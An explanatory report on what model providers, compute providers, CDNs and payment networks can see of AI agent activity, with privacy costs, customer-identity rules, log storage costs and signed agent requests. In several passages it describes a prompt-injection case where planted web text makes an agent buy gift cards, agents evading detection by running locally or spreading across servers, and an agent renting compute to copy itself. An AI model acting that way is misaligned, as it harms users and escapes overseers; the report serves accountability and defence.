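# Visibility into AI agent activity at infrastructure providers, and its privacy costs

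## Who can see what an AI agent does?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and services, with little human direction. A program that compares hotels, books a room, pays for it and emails the confirmation is an agent, while one that only recommends a hotel barely qualifies. The boundary is a matter of degree. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) places an image classifier near the bottom of the scale because it only makes predictions. A system that acts directly in the world toward long-term goals, without a person spelling out how, is near the top.

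An AI agent's reasoning usually happens on a company's servers, its web requests pass through other companies' networks, and its payments go through banks and card networks. Each of these companies can notice the agent, keep a record of it or cut it off. Chan and colleagues define visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They argue that regulators need this information to hold people accountable for harm and to judge whether existing rules still work. The same information includes details about the people agents act for, such as what they buy, read and ask about.

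### The parties

The operator is the person or organisation that sets an agent running and controls its instructions and tools. Most agents depend on a model provider, a company that runs a model on its own or rented machines and serves it to account holders over the internet. (Chan and colleagues call the operator the user and the model provider the deployer.) Few companies are model providers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all of them rely on three model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

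A compute provider rents out the machines on which models or agents run. It may be the same company as the model provider.

A content delivery network, or CDN, is a company whose servers stand between websites and their visitors, and can inspect or block requests. Websites use CDNs because a single server copes badly with heavy traffic, while a CDN can answer each visitor from a nearby machine that holds a copy of the page. About 55 million websites rely on one, according to Thompson, Sadeghi Jahromi and Abdou (2025), in *Fine-grained CDN Delegation*. To answer in a website's name, the CDN has to prove that it represents the site, and owners commonly allow this by giving it the site's private encryption key. The visitor's encrypted connection then ends at the CDN, though few visitors know this. *Quantifying User Password Exposure to Third-Party CDNs* (2023) found that 33% of websites that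 use a CDN and have a login page expose their users' passwords to the CDN in readable form.

A payment rail is a system that moves money, such as a card network, a bank transfer system or a stablecoin (a digital token designed to hold a steady value against a currency). An intermediary is any of these companies that an agent's activity passes through.

### Three ways to gain visibility

Chan and colleagues assess three kinds of measure that intermediaries could take.

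An agent identifier is a mark on an agent's outputs that shows an agent is acting, and sometimes which agent or for whom. On a web request it could be an extra line in the header, and on an image it could be a watermark, though a hostile user may easily remove that. Someone has to decide whether every output carries the mark or only important ones such as purchases, and whether the shop, the bank or other agents can read it. An identifier can also point to an "agent card" that lists the agent's underlying model, past incidents, tools and permissions, and the people behind it. Chan and colleagues give the example of a regulator who hears that an agent is running financial scams, matches the identifier on its transactions to a card, and asks the company serving the agent to investigate or shut it down.

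Real-time monitoring software checks an agent's activity as it happens and flags or blocks what looks wrong. It doesn't require a stored record. A messaging service, for example, can delete an abusive message as soon as a filter catches it without keeping anyone's chat history, and some businesses accept monitoring of their model use on the condition that no record is kept. However, real-time monitoring catches only what software can recognise immediately, such as a breach of a clear rule, a leak of sensitive data or spending above a cap. It can also miss harms that don't show in any one agent's behaviour. For example, a hundred agents that raise prices in step may be colluding, even though each increase looks normal on its own.

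An activity log is a stored record of an agent's inputs, outputs or actions, used mainly after something has gone wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists the contents of a full log as the prompts, any outside content that reached the model, the model's written reasoning, its planned and final actions, and the inputs and outputs of the surrounding software, all with timestamps and session identifiers. To show why investigators want this much detail, the paper gives the example of prompt injection, in which someone plants text on a web page that the agent then treats as an instruction. A complete log shows both the planted text and where the agent's outputs depart from its task. It also contains any private material the user typed, so the paper recommends redacted logs in ordinary incident reports and fuller ones only for investigators.

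Rather than immediate adoption, Chan and colleagues called for further study of how these measures would work and how to limit the harms they could cause, especially the loss of privacy and the concentration of power in a few companies. They suggested voluntary standards as a way to learn. *Law at the Speed of AI*, a proposal for legal infrastructure published in November 2026, still cites Chan and colleagues' three categories, along with their later scheme, which groups agent infrastructure by purpose: attributing actions to agents and their users, shaping how agents interact, and detecting and remedying harm.

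### One purchase, seen from several places

Suppose someone asks an agent to find and buy waterproof walking boots in size 42 for under 120 euros. The agent is a program on their laptop that calls a hosted model. The shop sits behind a CDN, and the agent pays with the operator's card.

The program starts by sending the model provider the instruction and a list of available tools, such as opening a page or filling in a form. The model cannot open anything itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model returns a structured request that names a tool and its settings, and the program on the laptop carries out the request and sends back the result with the conversation so far. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer. The provider therefore receives a running account of the errand, including the budget, the shoe size and the text of the pages. But the provider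 sees only what the laptop sends, not the browser itself, so an operator with something to hide can rewrite a page's content before passing it on.

Meanwhile the laptop's request for the boot page reaches a CDN server. According to Cloudflare's *Default HTTP Privacy*, the server drops some attack traffic based on its address alone, decrypts the rest, checks it against rules the shop has chosen, and either answers from a stored copy or forwards the request to the shop. Cloudflare does this in memory and writes nothing to disk except pages it stores for reuse, so the CDN can read a request without keeping it. The CDN cannot see the operator's prompt, and the visit may look like any other shopper's unless the agent identifies itself, for instance with a cryptographic signature on each request. Most of the agents Staufer and colleagues examined do not disclose by default that they are AI.

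Payment companies see part of the transaction at checkout. Mastercard's *Global Privacy Notice* says the company receives the card number, the merchant's name and location, the date and the total, but generally not the cardholder's name. For fraud prevention, it may also collect the internet address and the items bought. Visa's *Global Privacy Notice* (2026) lists much the same data, with item-level data only "in some instances". A card network's record therefore usually shows that a certain card was used to spend 112 euros at a certain shoe shop, but not the shoe size, the prompt or the fact that an AI agent made the purchase.

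| Party | What it sees | What it misses | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The instruction, the result, and whatever the laptop records | What the companies along the way keep | The program itself |
| Model provider | The account, the prompts, the actions the model requests, the results sent back | What the program actually did; anything altered on the laptop | Further model calls from that account |
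| Compute provider behind the model | The model provider's use of its machines | Ordinarily, the shopper and the errand | The model provider's machines, with every other customer's work on them |
| CDN | The visitor's internet address, the pages requested, the contents of forms | The prompt, the model account, visits to sites it does not serve | Requests to the shops it serves |
| Shop | The order, the delivery address, the customer account | The prompt, the model account, visits to other shops | The order |
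| Card network and issuing bank | The card, the merchant, the time and total; the bank also knows the cardholder | Usually the items; the reasoning behind the purchase | The payment, or all later use of the card |

Operators who install only one kind of monitoring tool can see less of what their own agent does than the table suggests. *AgentSight* (2025) sorts the tools for watching agents on a machine into two groups. One traces prompts and application events but misses what happens elsewhere in the system. The other records every system action but cannot distinguish a harmless task from a malicious one.

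### Four ways to run the same agent

Each row of the table depends on where the agent runs. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) distinguishes four deployment configurations as part of a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that are no longer under human control. The outsider in this study is an analyst who works from open sources, such as domain-name records and public code repositories, without access to any company's logs. A configuration that hides an agent's activity from this analyst can leave it fully visible to an intermediary.

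The boot purchase is an example of what they call hybrid execution, in which the agent acts on the operator's machine but does its reasoning at a model provider. Each round of reasoning produces a connection to the provider's known address, which an observer in the right part of the network can in principle notice. One security director they interviewed called watching this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". But ordinary software developers produce the same traffic all day, so a connection on its own shows very little.

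In the cloud-hosted configuration, an organisation runs the agent for its own purposes in a data centre or a cloud subscription. If the shopper's employer ran the boot-buying agent in a cloud subscription, a compute provider would be involved on the agent's side, and the employer could keep a detailed trace of each step. Bollinger and colleagues' analyst would see almost nothing unless someone left a dashboard or trace file exposed. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has local and web versions, which show how much the agent's location affects what the provider can see. Anthropic's *Data usage* explains that the local version sends the company the user's prompts and the model's outputs, while the web version runs on machines that Anthropic manages and sends all its outbound traffic through a proxy that logs it. With the web version, Anthropic therefore has its own record of the agent's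 network traffic and doesn't have to rely on what a laptop reports.

When an agent is embedded in a vendor's product, the vendor and the client share the operator's role. The vendor chooses the tools and most of the instructions, and the client switches the agent on and grants it access to company data. The vendor may serve hundreds of clients with the same agent. Each client receives a filtered report on its own activity, so only the vendor can see when the same fault appears at many clients at once. An outside analyst can do little more than check the vendor's security and any published list of software components before the agent starts work.

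A fully local agent runs on the operator's own hardware with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The operator has no model account or bill, and the agent's reasoning doesn't pass through any company. According to Bollinger and colleagues, such an agent leaves close to zero traces visible from outside. The machine still produces detailed records, but they stay on the machine. Page requests and form entries do leave it, but they come from the same device, browser and network connection that a person would use. A software engineer interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues said that the agent's traces cannot be distinguished from a human user's.

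When the model moves onto the laptop, the agent still has to buy the boots online, so the CDN still decrypts the request and the card network still receives the same total. These companies see a customer, but no company now holds both the prompt and the account. "Near zero" therefore describes the evidence that an agent is at work, while the purchase itself remains as visible as anyone else's.

How much this gap matters depends on how many harmful agents would run locally. Some of Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees doubted that many could. The same engineer called models on consumer machines costing under 5,000 dollars "really not that smart", and the security director said a frontier-capable system needs at least eight to sixteen specialised processors. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, add that even malicious operators have preferred hosted models, and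 cite a suspected state-sponsored group that used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets. But Bollinger and colleagues also report an analysis of 8,608 repositories of open-weight models modified to weaken their safety training, which had been downloaded 43.1 million times in total. The modified models complied with 80% of unsafe prompts, against 19.2% for the originals. Judgements about what a cheap computer can run also go out of date quickly. And as Chan and colleagues point out, an operator who lacks the hardware can rent it. There is still no model provider involved in that case, but there is a compute provider that can identify the customer and switch off the machine.

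### Seeing, attributing and stopping

In a variation on this purchase, the agent reads a page with a planted instruction to buy gift cards while comparing boots on the laptop, and it buys ten. The shop and the card network both have records of the ten unusual purchases. The model provider has the account, the planted text and the model's response to it, but nobody has complained to the provider, and the shop's records don't show which provider to ask. Chocron and colleagues describe this as evidence split across parties, where the victim observes the actions, the provider observes the model calls, and neither can connect the two from its own records.

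Attribution means connecting an observed action to the account or operator behind it. The gift cards are an easy case because the bank can link the payment to a named cardholder. An agent that sends abusive messages or probes a company's servers leaves no such payment trail. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that human attackers pose the same problem and that investigators can solve single cases by combining platform records, money trails and legal process. But they worry that agents can cause incidents faster than investigators can work through them, because each case takes a separate investigation across several organisations. They propose planting a distinctive string, such as an invented reference code, in material the agent will read, then asking the provider to search a narrow window of its logs for it. The method requires a provider that keeps logs, so it doesn't work for fully local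 agents.

More detailed records of an agent's actions do not by themselves establish who is responsible for them. *Auditable Agents* (2026) treats what an agent did and who is responsible as separate questions, and concludes that current tracing and dashboard tools do not address responsibility at all.

Stopping an agent is a separate task from attributing its actions, and sometimes doesn't require attribution. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected and contained the July 2026 break-in on its own, and the link to OpenAI's agents emerged only when the two companies' investigations came together. Attribution can also come too late to prevent harm. Investigators who open a log a week after the gift-card purchases may identify the account beyond doubt, but by then the money is gone.

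Halting capacity, the ability to stop a particular harmful agent in time to prevent a substantial part of its harm, therefore requires more than visibility. Someone has to recognise the harm while it is happening and have a control that can stop the agent. Most of the controls in the table affect only part of the agent. If the bank declines the third gift card, the agent is still running and can try another shop. If the model provider suspends the account, the agent can no longer reason, but a determined operator can open a new account or switch to another provider. Agents may also start other agents for parts of a task, and Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that no method existed for determining when an agent had done so. An intermediary that shuts down the agent it can see may leave those other agents running under different accounts.

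## What can cloud and model providers record about agents?

A compute provider and a model provider may serve the same harmful agent, but they hold different records about it. The compute provider has the customer's account and billing details, a list of the machines the customer rents, and records of how hard those machines work and how much data moves in and out. The model provider also has account and billing details, plus the prompts and outputs. If the agent that bought the boots had run on a rented server, the compute provider would have seen only a small server that ran for perhaps twenty minutes and exchanged a few megabytes with other computers.

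After an incident, investigators can learn different things from the two sets of records. Suppose a company finds that someone has been probing its systems from a cloud provider's internet address. The cloud provider can look up which customer had that address at the time. But to learn whether the customer ordered the attack or the agent started it without being told to, an investigator needs the prompts and outputs, which the cloud provider ordinarily doesn't have.

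### Inferring a workload without reading it

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that compute providers act as go-betweens for governments and AI developers, much as banks help to enforce the law on money laundering. They describe four roles:

- A securer protects models and customer data from theft.
- A record keeper stores high-level information about who used its machines and how much.
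- A verifier checks customers' identities and whether their use of the machines matches what they have declared.
- An enforcer limits or cuts off customers who break the rules.

Record keeping takes little extra work, because compute providers already collect most of the data to bill customers, maintain their machines and detect fraud. Verification means analysing the data and sometimes questioning the customer, as a bank might ask about an odd transfer. Heim and colleagues would have providers keep most records internal until a warrant or a specific legal duty requires disclosure.

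They argue that a compute provider can learn two useful things about a job, one of which is its type, without opening the customer's files. In 2024, a company training a frontier model typically used tens of thousands of AI accelerators (chips built for AI work) at a fairly constant rate. The machines exchanged data in regular patterns and communicated little with the outside internet. Serving a finished model to the public, by contrast, creates outside traffic all day as requests arrive and answers leave.

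A provider can also estimate the amount of computation a customer uses from billing data, by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the hours of use and an assumed utilisation rate. The result is an upper limit for any single job, because the customer may have split the machines between several jobs or left some idle. Power consumption, counters on the chips and traffic between machines can narrow the estimate. Heim and colleagues calculate that a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report, would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days.

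Experiments give some support to this kind of inference. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers trained on a dataset of more than 3,000 accelerator jobs that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. They caution that in most such studies the researchers ran the jobs themselves, on a narrow range of hardware, and that real customers' workloads are messier. They add that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a false alarm means reporting a customer to a regulator.

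### From training runs to small agents

Heim and colleagues limit their proposal to frontier AI and exclude services that only give customers access to a ready-made model. Much of the method depends on how much hardware a customer rents, so a provider can ignore nearly all its customers and look closely at the few who rent enough to train a frontier model. A harmful agent may well belong to a customer the provider ignores.

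An operator running an open-weight model might rent eight accelerators, the low end of what one of Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees thought a frontier-capable system needs. Eight chips are one 7,500th of 60,000, so over the same 90 days and at the same utilisation they would perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Many university groups and small companies rent that much. Accelerators are also used for graphics and scientific computing, so a provider can't tell from the hardware alone whether the customer is running AI at all.

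A single agent uses even less computation. Generating a token (a word or piece of a word) takes roughly two operations for each parameter the model uses, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations per token. An agent that writes 5 million tokens a day would use 10<sup>18</sup> operations a day, and would take 100 million days to reach the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. Reading its inputs adds to the total, but not nearly enough to make one agent look like a training run. A million such agents would reach the threshold in 100 days. But if they all used the same model provider, the company renting machines to that provider would see only one very large customer, and could not tell the agents apart from each other or from people using a chatbot.

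Many agents need no accelerator on the operator's side. When a model provider runs the model, the rest of the agent can run on the cheapest kind of rented server, and its connections to the provider look like those of any other software that uses a model.

When harmful agents are rare, most alarms can be false even if the classifier is accurate. If one rented server in 1,000 hosts a harmful agent, and a classifier is right 95% of the time about both harmful and harmless servers, then among a million servers it would flag 950 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 49,950 harmless ones. Fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. The 95% figure is generous, since the experiments above tested whether software could recognise types of model, which is easier than recognising bad intent.

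Agents are also easier to hide than large training runs. A developer hiding a training run has to break it into pieces or disguise its pattern, and Heim and colleagues expect such disguises to slow the work down. An operator with a hundred agents can easily put them on a hundred servers under several accounts, because the agents are already separate programs.

| Compute provider's record | Large training run | Small agent |
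|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, login addresses | Identifies the developer, if the details are true | Identifies the operator, if the details are true |
| Machines rented and hours billed | Tens of thousands of accelerators for weeks or months | One ordinary server, or a few accelerators |
| Power use and traffic between machines | A steady, recognisable pattern | Little that sets it apart |
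| Traffic to the internet | Very little during the run | Visits to websites and perhaps a model provider, as with many ordinary programs |
| Code, prompts and data | The provider ordinarily doesn't inspect them | The provider ordinarily doesn't inspect them |

The first row also applies to agents, as does the power to close an account, which Heim and colleagues rate as highly feasible. They consider it currently impossible to block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. One of their examples of enforcement is disabling an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. A compute provider could do this quickly once a victim reported the server's address, but it could seldom have identified that server beforehand from its own usage data.

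### Checking who the customer is

The account may be the most useful record, but its value depends on whether the name on it is real. A know-your-customer (KYC) check verifies a customer's identity before or during service. Banks have long had to make these checks, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes extending them to the cloud.

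Under the scheme, checks would begin at a threshold of computation, initially about the amount used to train GPT-4. At the time, this would have covered only a handful of models. A company approaching the threshold would give the compute provider its proof of incorporation, its directors and its purpose, along with the birth dates, home addresses and government identity numbers of its key staff and owners. The provider would verify these details, keep records and watch for use that didn't fit the stated purpose. It would report to the government only customers that matched a "high-risk" profile, for example because they were on a sanctions list or their funding was unclear.

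Egan and Heim leave the computation used to run finished models out of scope. But in a footnote they consider that an AI agent might try to obtain computing power for itself, perhaps to make copies. They suggest identity checks could ensure that a legitimate legal entity stands behind each account. However, an agent copying itself onto eight rented chips would stay far below the threshold for those checks. To stop it, the provider would have to check small customers as well, and Egan and Heim argue against lowering the threshold that far because it would burden the industry and collect too much information to be useful. It is hard to see how identity checks alone could spare small customers and still catch agents that rent so few chips.

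The US Commerce Department proposed a much broader scheme in January 2024. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, would have required US compute providers to verify the identity of all foreign customers, however little they rented. The Bureau was concerned that foreign hackers rent American servers, use them for an attack and quickly move to new ones. Some buy through foreign resellers, who may not know their customers' identities.

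The proposed rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, covers any service that provides basic computing resources on which customers can run software of their choice, including free trials. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Cloud Services Compliance Scrutiny on Foreign Access to US Infrastructure*, this would include content delivery networks. A company that only answers requests to its own model would probably not be covered, since its customers can't install software. If it also rented out machines on which customers could run an agent's code, that part of its business might be covered.

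Before opening an account, the provider would collect a foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address and telephone number. It would also record the internet addresses from which the customer used or managed the account, with the date and time of each access. For a company, it would have to identify anyone who controlled the business or owned at least 25% of it. The provider would keep these records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Americans would be exempt from most of this, but they would first have to supply some identifying information so that the provider could establish that they were American.

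Most of these records would stay with the provider, available to law enforcement on request. In an annual report to Commerce, the provider would describe its procedures and state how many customers it had and how many foreign accounts it hadn't verified. In a separate report, it would name any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce could also order providers to refuse or restrict accounts for particular foreigners, or for customers in a particular country. The proposal would not have required providers to record which of their customers were running agents.

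ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the aim of the proposed measures but called them ineffective. Others had already told the Bureau that skilled attackers would get around identity verification. Feldgoise and Dohmen, in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, considered customer identification an important step despite its limits, but wanted the government to delay the provisions on AI models until allies had adopted similar ones.

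Such identity checks would probably help only modestly with agents. An operator whose agent goes wrong by accident has usually given a real name and a working card, so the provider can already find them. An operator who plans an attack can use a stolen identity, break into someone else's account or rent from a provider in another country. The checks would mainly hinder people who mean harm but won't go to much trouble. They would also make it harder for an agent to open an account for itself until it could obtain convincing documents.

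### What became of the Commerce rule

Commerce does not appear to have adopted or formally withdrawn the 2024 proposal. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as proposed but not enacted. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Executive Order for Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) Providers* ends in April 2024, when the public comment period closed. The proposal's reports on AI training and duties concerning foreign resellers came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The main identity requirement rests on an older order, from January 2021.

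In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security added customer checks to its export controls on chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against exporting certain chips to China and Macau with case-by-case review. Applicants must show, among other things, that whoever receives the chips will run rigorous KYC checks to keep prohibited users from accessing them remotely, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

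A broader rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now require a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The same applies if only the customer's ultimate parent company is based there. Data centre operators therefore have a strong reason to check who owns their larger customers, since they can't otherwise tell whether a licence is required.

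The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2026 rule concerns large amounts of computing power and the nationality of the companies that use it. It is not a substitute for the 2024 proposal, which the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), does not mention. The new rule is unlikely to affect someone in Canada who rents a single server for a fraudulent agent.

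### What providers keep today

With no general rule, compute providers decide for themselves what customer information to collect. Companies that responded to an earlier consultation told the Bureau that there was no uniform set of data, though providers normally required an email address and a means of payment. Heim and colleagues found that providers' privacy policies also covered IP addresses, device details, times of access and sometimes government identity documents. Customers can falsify much of this, but the hours they rent a machine are much harder to falsify because the provider measures them itself.

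Model providers' records are more detailed but often short-lived. In 2025, OpenAI by default kept developers' prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Anthropic could keep material for up to two years if its safety filters had flagged it. Both companies also offered some business customers zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't store a prompt after returning the answer, though the customer may still keep its own log.

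A retention period acts as a deadline for noticing harm. Suppose the agent that bought ten gift cards did so just after the cardholder's monthly statement came out. The purchases would appear on the next statement about 30 days later, and by the time the cardholder had complained and the bank had worked out which model provider to ask, the prompts would probably be gone. With a zero-retention contract they would have disappeared within moments. In either case the provider might still have billing data that showed when the account was active and how many tokens it used. That could support a guess about which account was involved, but it wouldn't reveal the planted instruction that caused the purchases. (How investigators could search or preserve logs in time is a separate problem.)

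Confidential computing limits what a compute provider can see. The customer's program runs in a protected part of the processor, where the provider can't read the program's code or data. Nvidia's H100 and recent server processors from AMD and Intel have this feature, and large compute providers increasingly offer it. The provider still knows who the customer is and how long the machine runs, and it can switch the machine off.

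Heim and colleagues describe how the same hardware could also let a customer prove one fact about a job, such as that it ran a particular safety test, without revealing anything else. An operator might use this to prove that a monitoring program was running alongside an agent. However, Heim and colleagues note that nobody has fully validated these techniques in commercial use. The techniques also depend on the operator being willing to provide proof.

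Some cloud services now label individual agents. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, introduced one such service in 2025. According to AWS's *Introducing Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity*, each agent receives its own identity, with a name, an Amazon resource name, and the times it was created and last updated. The resource name is AWS's standard label for anything a customer runs, and it normally contains the customer's account number. The service also checks who is trying to start an agent and, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon releases identity and access management service for agentic AI*, manages the credentials the agent uses to reach other tools and services.

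The AWS service lets a company with 500 agents find out which one deleted the wrong files and withdraw that agent's credentials without stopping the others. But AWS designed the service to help customers manage their own agents, and it covers only the agents they choose to register. Someone who wants to hide an agent's activity can rent an ordinary server and run the agent there without registering it. AWS would then have the same billing and traffic records as for any other server.

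### What would it cost to store everything?

A rough calculation suggests that providers could store longer records, even though agents produce so much text. An agent that writes 5 million tokens a day, at about 4 bytes each, produces 20 megabytes (MB) a day, roughly the size of a few photographs. A million of these agents would write 20 terabytes (TB) a day, or 3.6 petabytes (PB) over 180 days. If each agent makes 10,000 calls to the model per day and the provider stores only 200 bytes of metadata about each call, such as the time, account and output length, the 180-day total falls to 360 TB.

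Inputs take up much more storage than outputs. Each call repeats the conversation so far, so a provider that saved every call in full would store the same text repeatedly. If the average call contained 50,000 tokens of input, the provider would store a hundred times as much input as output. A sensible provider would store only what was new in each call, such as the web page the agent had just opened. The table assumes 2,000 new tokens per call and a storage price of 20 dollars per terabyte per month, close to the list price of ordinary cloud storage in 2025.

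| What the provider stores | Per agent per day | A million agents over 180 days | Monthly cost of holding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | 2 MB | 360 TB | $7,200 |
| Outputs | 20 MB | 3.6 PB | $72,000 |
| Outputs and new inputs | 100 MB | 18 PB | $360,000 |
| Outputs and the full input of every call | 2.02 GB | 364 PB | $7.3 million |

With a million agents, storing outputs costs about 7 cents per agent per month, and storing both outputs and new inputs costs 36 cents. If generating text cost only one dollar per million tokens, each agent's output alone would cost 150 dollars a month. Storing outputs and new inputs would add about a quarter of one percent to that bill, and the most wasteful storage method would add around 5%. Compression would reduce these figures, while images, video and backup copies would increase them. Even if storage cost five times as much, keeping outputs and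 new inputs would cost less than two dollars per agent per month.

Besides paying for disks, a provider has to make the logs searchable, protect them from theft, answer legal requests and pay for the consequences if they leak. These costs are harder to estimate than storage, and they depend more on how sensitive the records are than on how much space they take up. Keeping only metadata instead of outputs would save about 6 cents per agent per month, so a provider that deletes prompts after 30 days, or never stores them, is unlikely to be doing it to save on storage. Business customers ask for zero retention because they don't want another company to hold copies of the trade secrets, client files and employees' private messages in their prompts.

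## How can websites and content delivery networks tell which agent is calling?

In the earlier gift-card example, the shop couldn't tell which model provider to ask about the order. An agent identifier attached to the requests it receives could let the shop identify the provider. The identifier could also help the shop, or the CDN in front of it, slow down or refuse a particular agent while that agent is still on the site.

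### What should an identifier name?

Suppose a travel company builds a booking agent on a cloud platform, and 10,000 people use it. One of them, Maria, asks it to find a hotel. The identifier on the agent's requests could name the cloud platform, the travel company, this run of the agent, or Maria. If it names the travel company, a hotel with a complaint knows whom to contact. If it names the run, the hotel can refuse one malfunctioning session without blocking the company's other customers. If it names Maria, the hotel can hold her responsible for the bill, but it can also recognise her the next time she checks its prices.

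In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose identifiers for single instances of an AI system, such as one chat session, much as each Boeing 747 has its own registration. Anyone dealing with the instance could then check, for example, whether it has a safety certificate. They think identifiers are most worthwhile when a system can have a large effect, such as by making payments or contacting people. Maria's agent could therefore compare hotels without an identifier and present one only when it books. This would leave fewer traces of what she looked at, but it wouldn't help a small hotel whose website is overloaded by agents that only read pages.

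An instance number doesn't show who is responsible for an agent's mistake. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats the link between an agent and a legally responsible person or company as a separate matter, called identity binding. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a link could also carry the user's permission, using three tokens built on the technology behind "log in with Google" buttons. One identifies the user, another describes the agent, and a delegation token records what the user has authorised the agent to do. The boot buyer's delegation token might cover footwear under 120 euros until Friday. A shop that checked it could have refused the gift cards without knowing about the planted instruction.

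A shop that checks an agent's permissions may not need a name. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that knowing which software sent a request does little to help a service decide whether to allow it, and that a service can confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it. Flanagan also notes that developers have often blurred the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it. The difference matters when an agent starts a second agent to do part of the job, because both may run the same software with different permissions.

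The designer also has to choose who can read the identifier. If it is in the header of a web request, the website and its CDN can read it, but encryption hides it from most other companies that carry the traffic. The bank that later handles the payment never receives that header, so it needs a separate identifier or a copy from the website.

### One signed request

Websites have traditionally recognised automated visitors by their user-agent string or their internet address, but Cloudflare argued in May 2025 that both methods no longer worked. The user-agent string is a line of text that a program sends to identify itself. Any program can copy another's string, and many agents send Chrome's because they are controlling a Chrome browser. Cloud companies reassign internet addresses and share them between customers, so a list of an agent's addresses soon goes out of date.

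Cloudflare's proposed replacement, Web Bot Auth, uses cryptographic signatures. The company that runs an agent creates a pair of keys. It makes signatures with the private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes the public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to make one. The current specification is *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft by engineers at Cloudflare and Google.

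Suppose the boot buyer now uses an agent that runs on a company's servers instead of a laptop. The company, Shopagent, has published its public key in a directory at a standard location on its own domain. At noon the agent opens a page at Bootshop, and Shopagent's software signs the following items:

| Signed item | In this request | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Bootshop's domain | Makes the signature useless at other shops |
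| Location of the keys | Shopagent's domain | Shows the CDN where to find the public key |
| Time created | 12:00:00 | Starts the period of validity |
| Time of expiry | 12:01:00 | Ends it |
| Key ID | A short code computed from the public key | Picks out the right key if the directory holds several |
| Tag | "web-bot-auth" | Separates this signature from those made for other purposes |

The request then goes out with three extra headers. Signature-Agent gives the location of the keys. Signature-Input lists what the signature covers, along with the times, key ID and tag. Signature holds the signature itself.

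The CDN in front of Bootshop handles the request in four steps:

1. It reads the location of the keys and fetches Shopagent's directory, unless it already has a recent copy.
2. It finds the public key that matches the key ID.
3. It reassembles the signed items from the request it has received and checks the signature against them. If anyone has changed one of the items, the check fails.
4. It confirms that the signature hasn't expired, and then applies whatever rule Bootshop has set for Shopagent.

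Bootshop could run the same check on its own server, but a CDN can do it more efficiently because it can use one copy of the directory for all the websites it serves. Neither Bootshop nor the CDN has to arrange anything with Shopagent beforehand, which makes the scheme more practical than giving every website a separate password for every agent.

The CDN has to record which directory each key came from. Otherwise an impostor could publish a key on their own domain, wait for the CDN to store it, and then sign a request with it while naming Shopagent as the sender. A CDN that searched its stored keys by ID alone would find a match and attribute the request to Shopagent. Shopagent couldn't prevent this, because the CDN would never check its directory. Meunier and Major therefore treat the directory's location and the key as a pair. The location is the lasting identifier, so Shopagent can replace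 its keys regularly and websites will still recognise it.

### What the signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a private key that matches a public key in Shopagent's directory signed those items. According to Meunier and Major, it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone has authorised the request. The protocol doesn't authenticate human users or define a way to delegate authority. An agent following a planted instruction would sign its requests as usual.

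A signature may prove less than a shop expects. An agent can comply with the draft by signing only the shop's domain, but that signature is valid for any page or form at the shop until it expires, so someone who copied it could attach it to a different request. The agent's developer can prevent much of this by having the agent also sign the page address and the type of request. The contents of a form stay unprotected unless the agent adds and signs a digest of them (a short code that changes if the contents change). If Bootshop wanted to prove in a dispute that Shopagent's agent had ordered ten gift cards, a signature covering only the domain would show only that the agent had contacted the shop around that time. Bootshop would have to rely on its own records for the order.

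A short lifetime limits how long a signature can be reused. Meunier and Major recommend at most 24 hours. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) says Cloudflare suggests about a minute, because it doesn't check whether a signature has already appeared. Theft of the private key is more serious, since the thief can make new signatures. Shopagent can remove the stolen key from its directory but can't notify every website at once, so each CDN will keep accepting the key until it next refreshes its copy of the directory.

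Even the basic signature would help an investigator. In the gift-card case, the shop's log would contain Shopagent's domain and the time of each request. The shop could send these to Shopagent. If Shopagent had kept its own records, it could search the few seconds around each request to find the session and the account.

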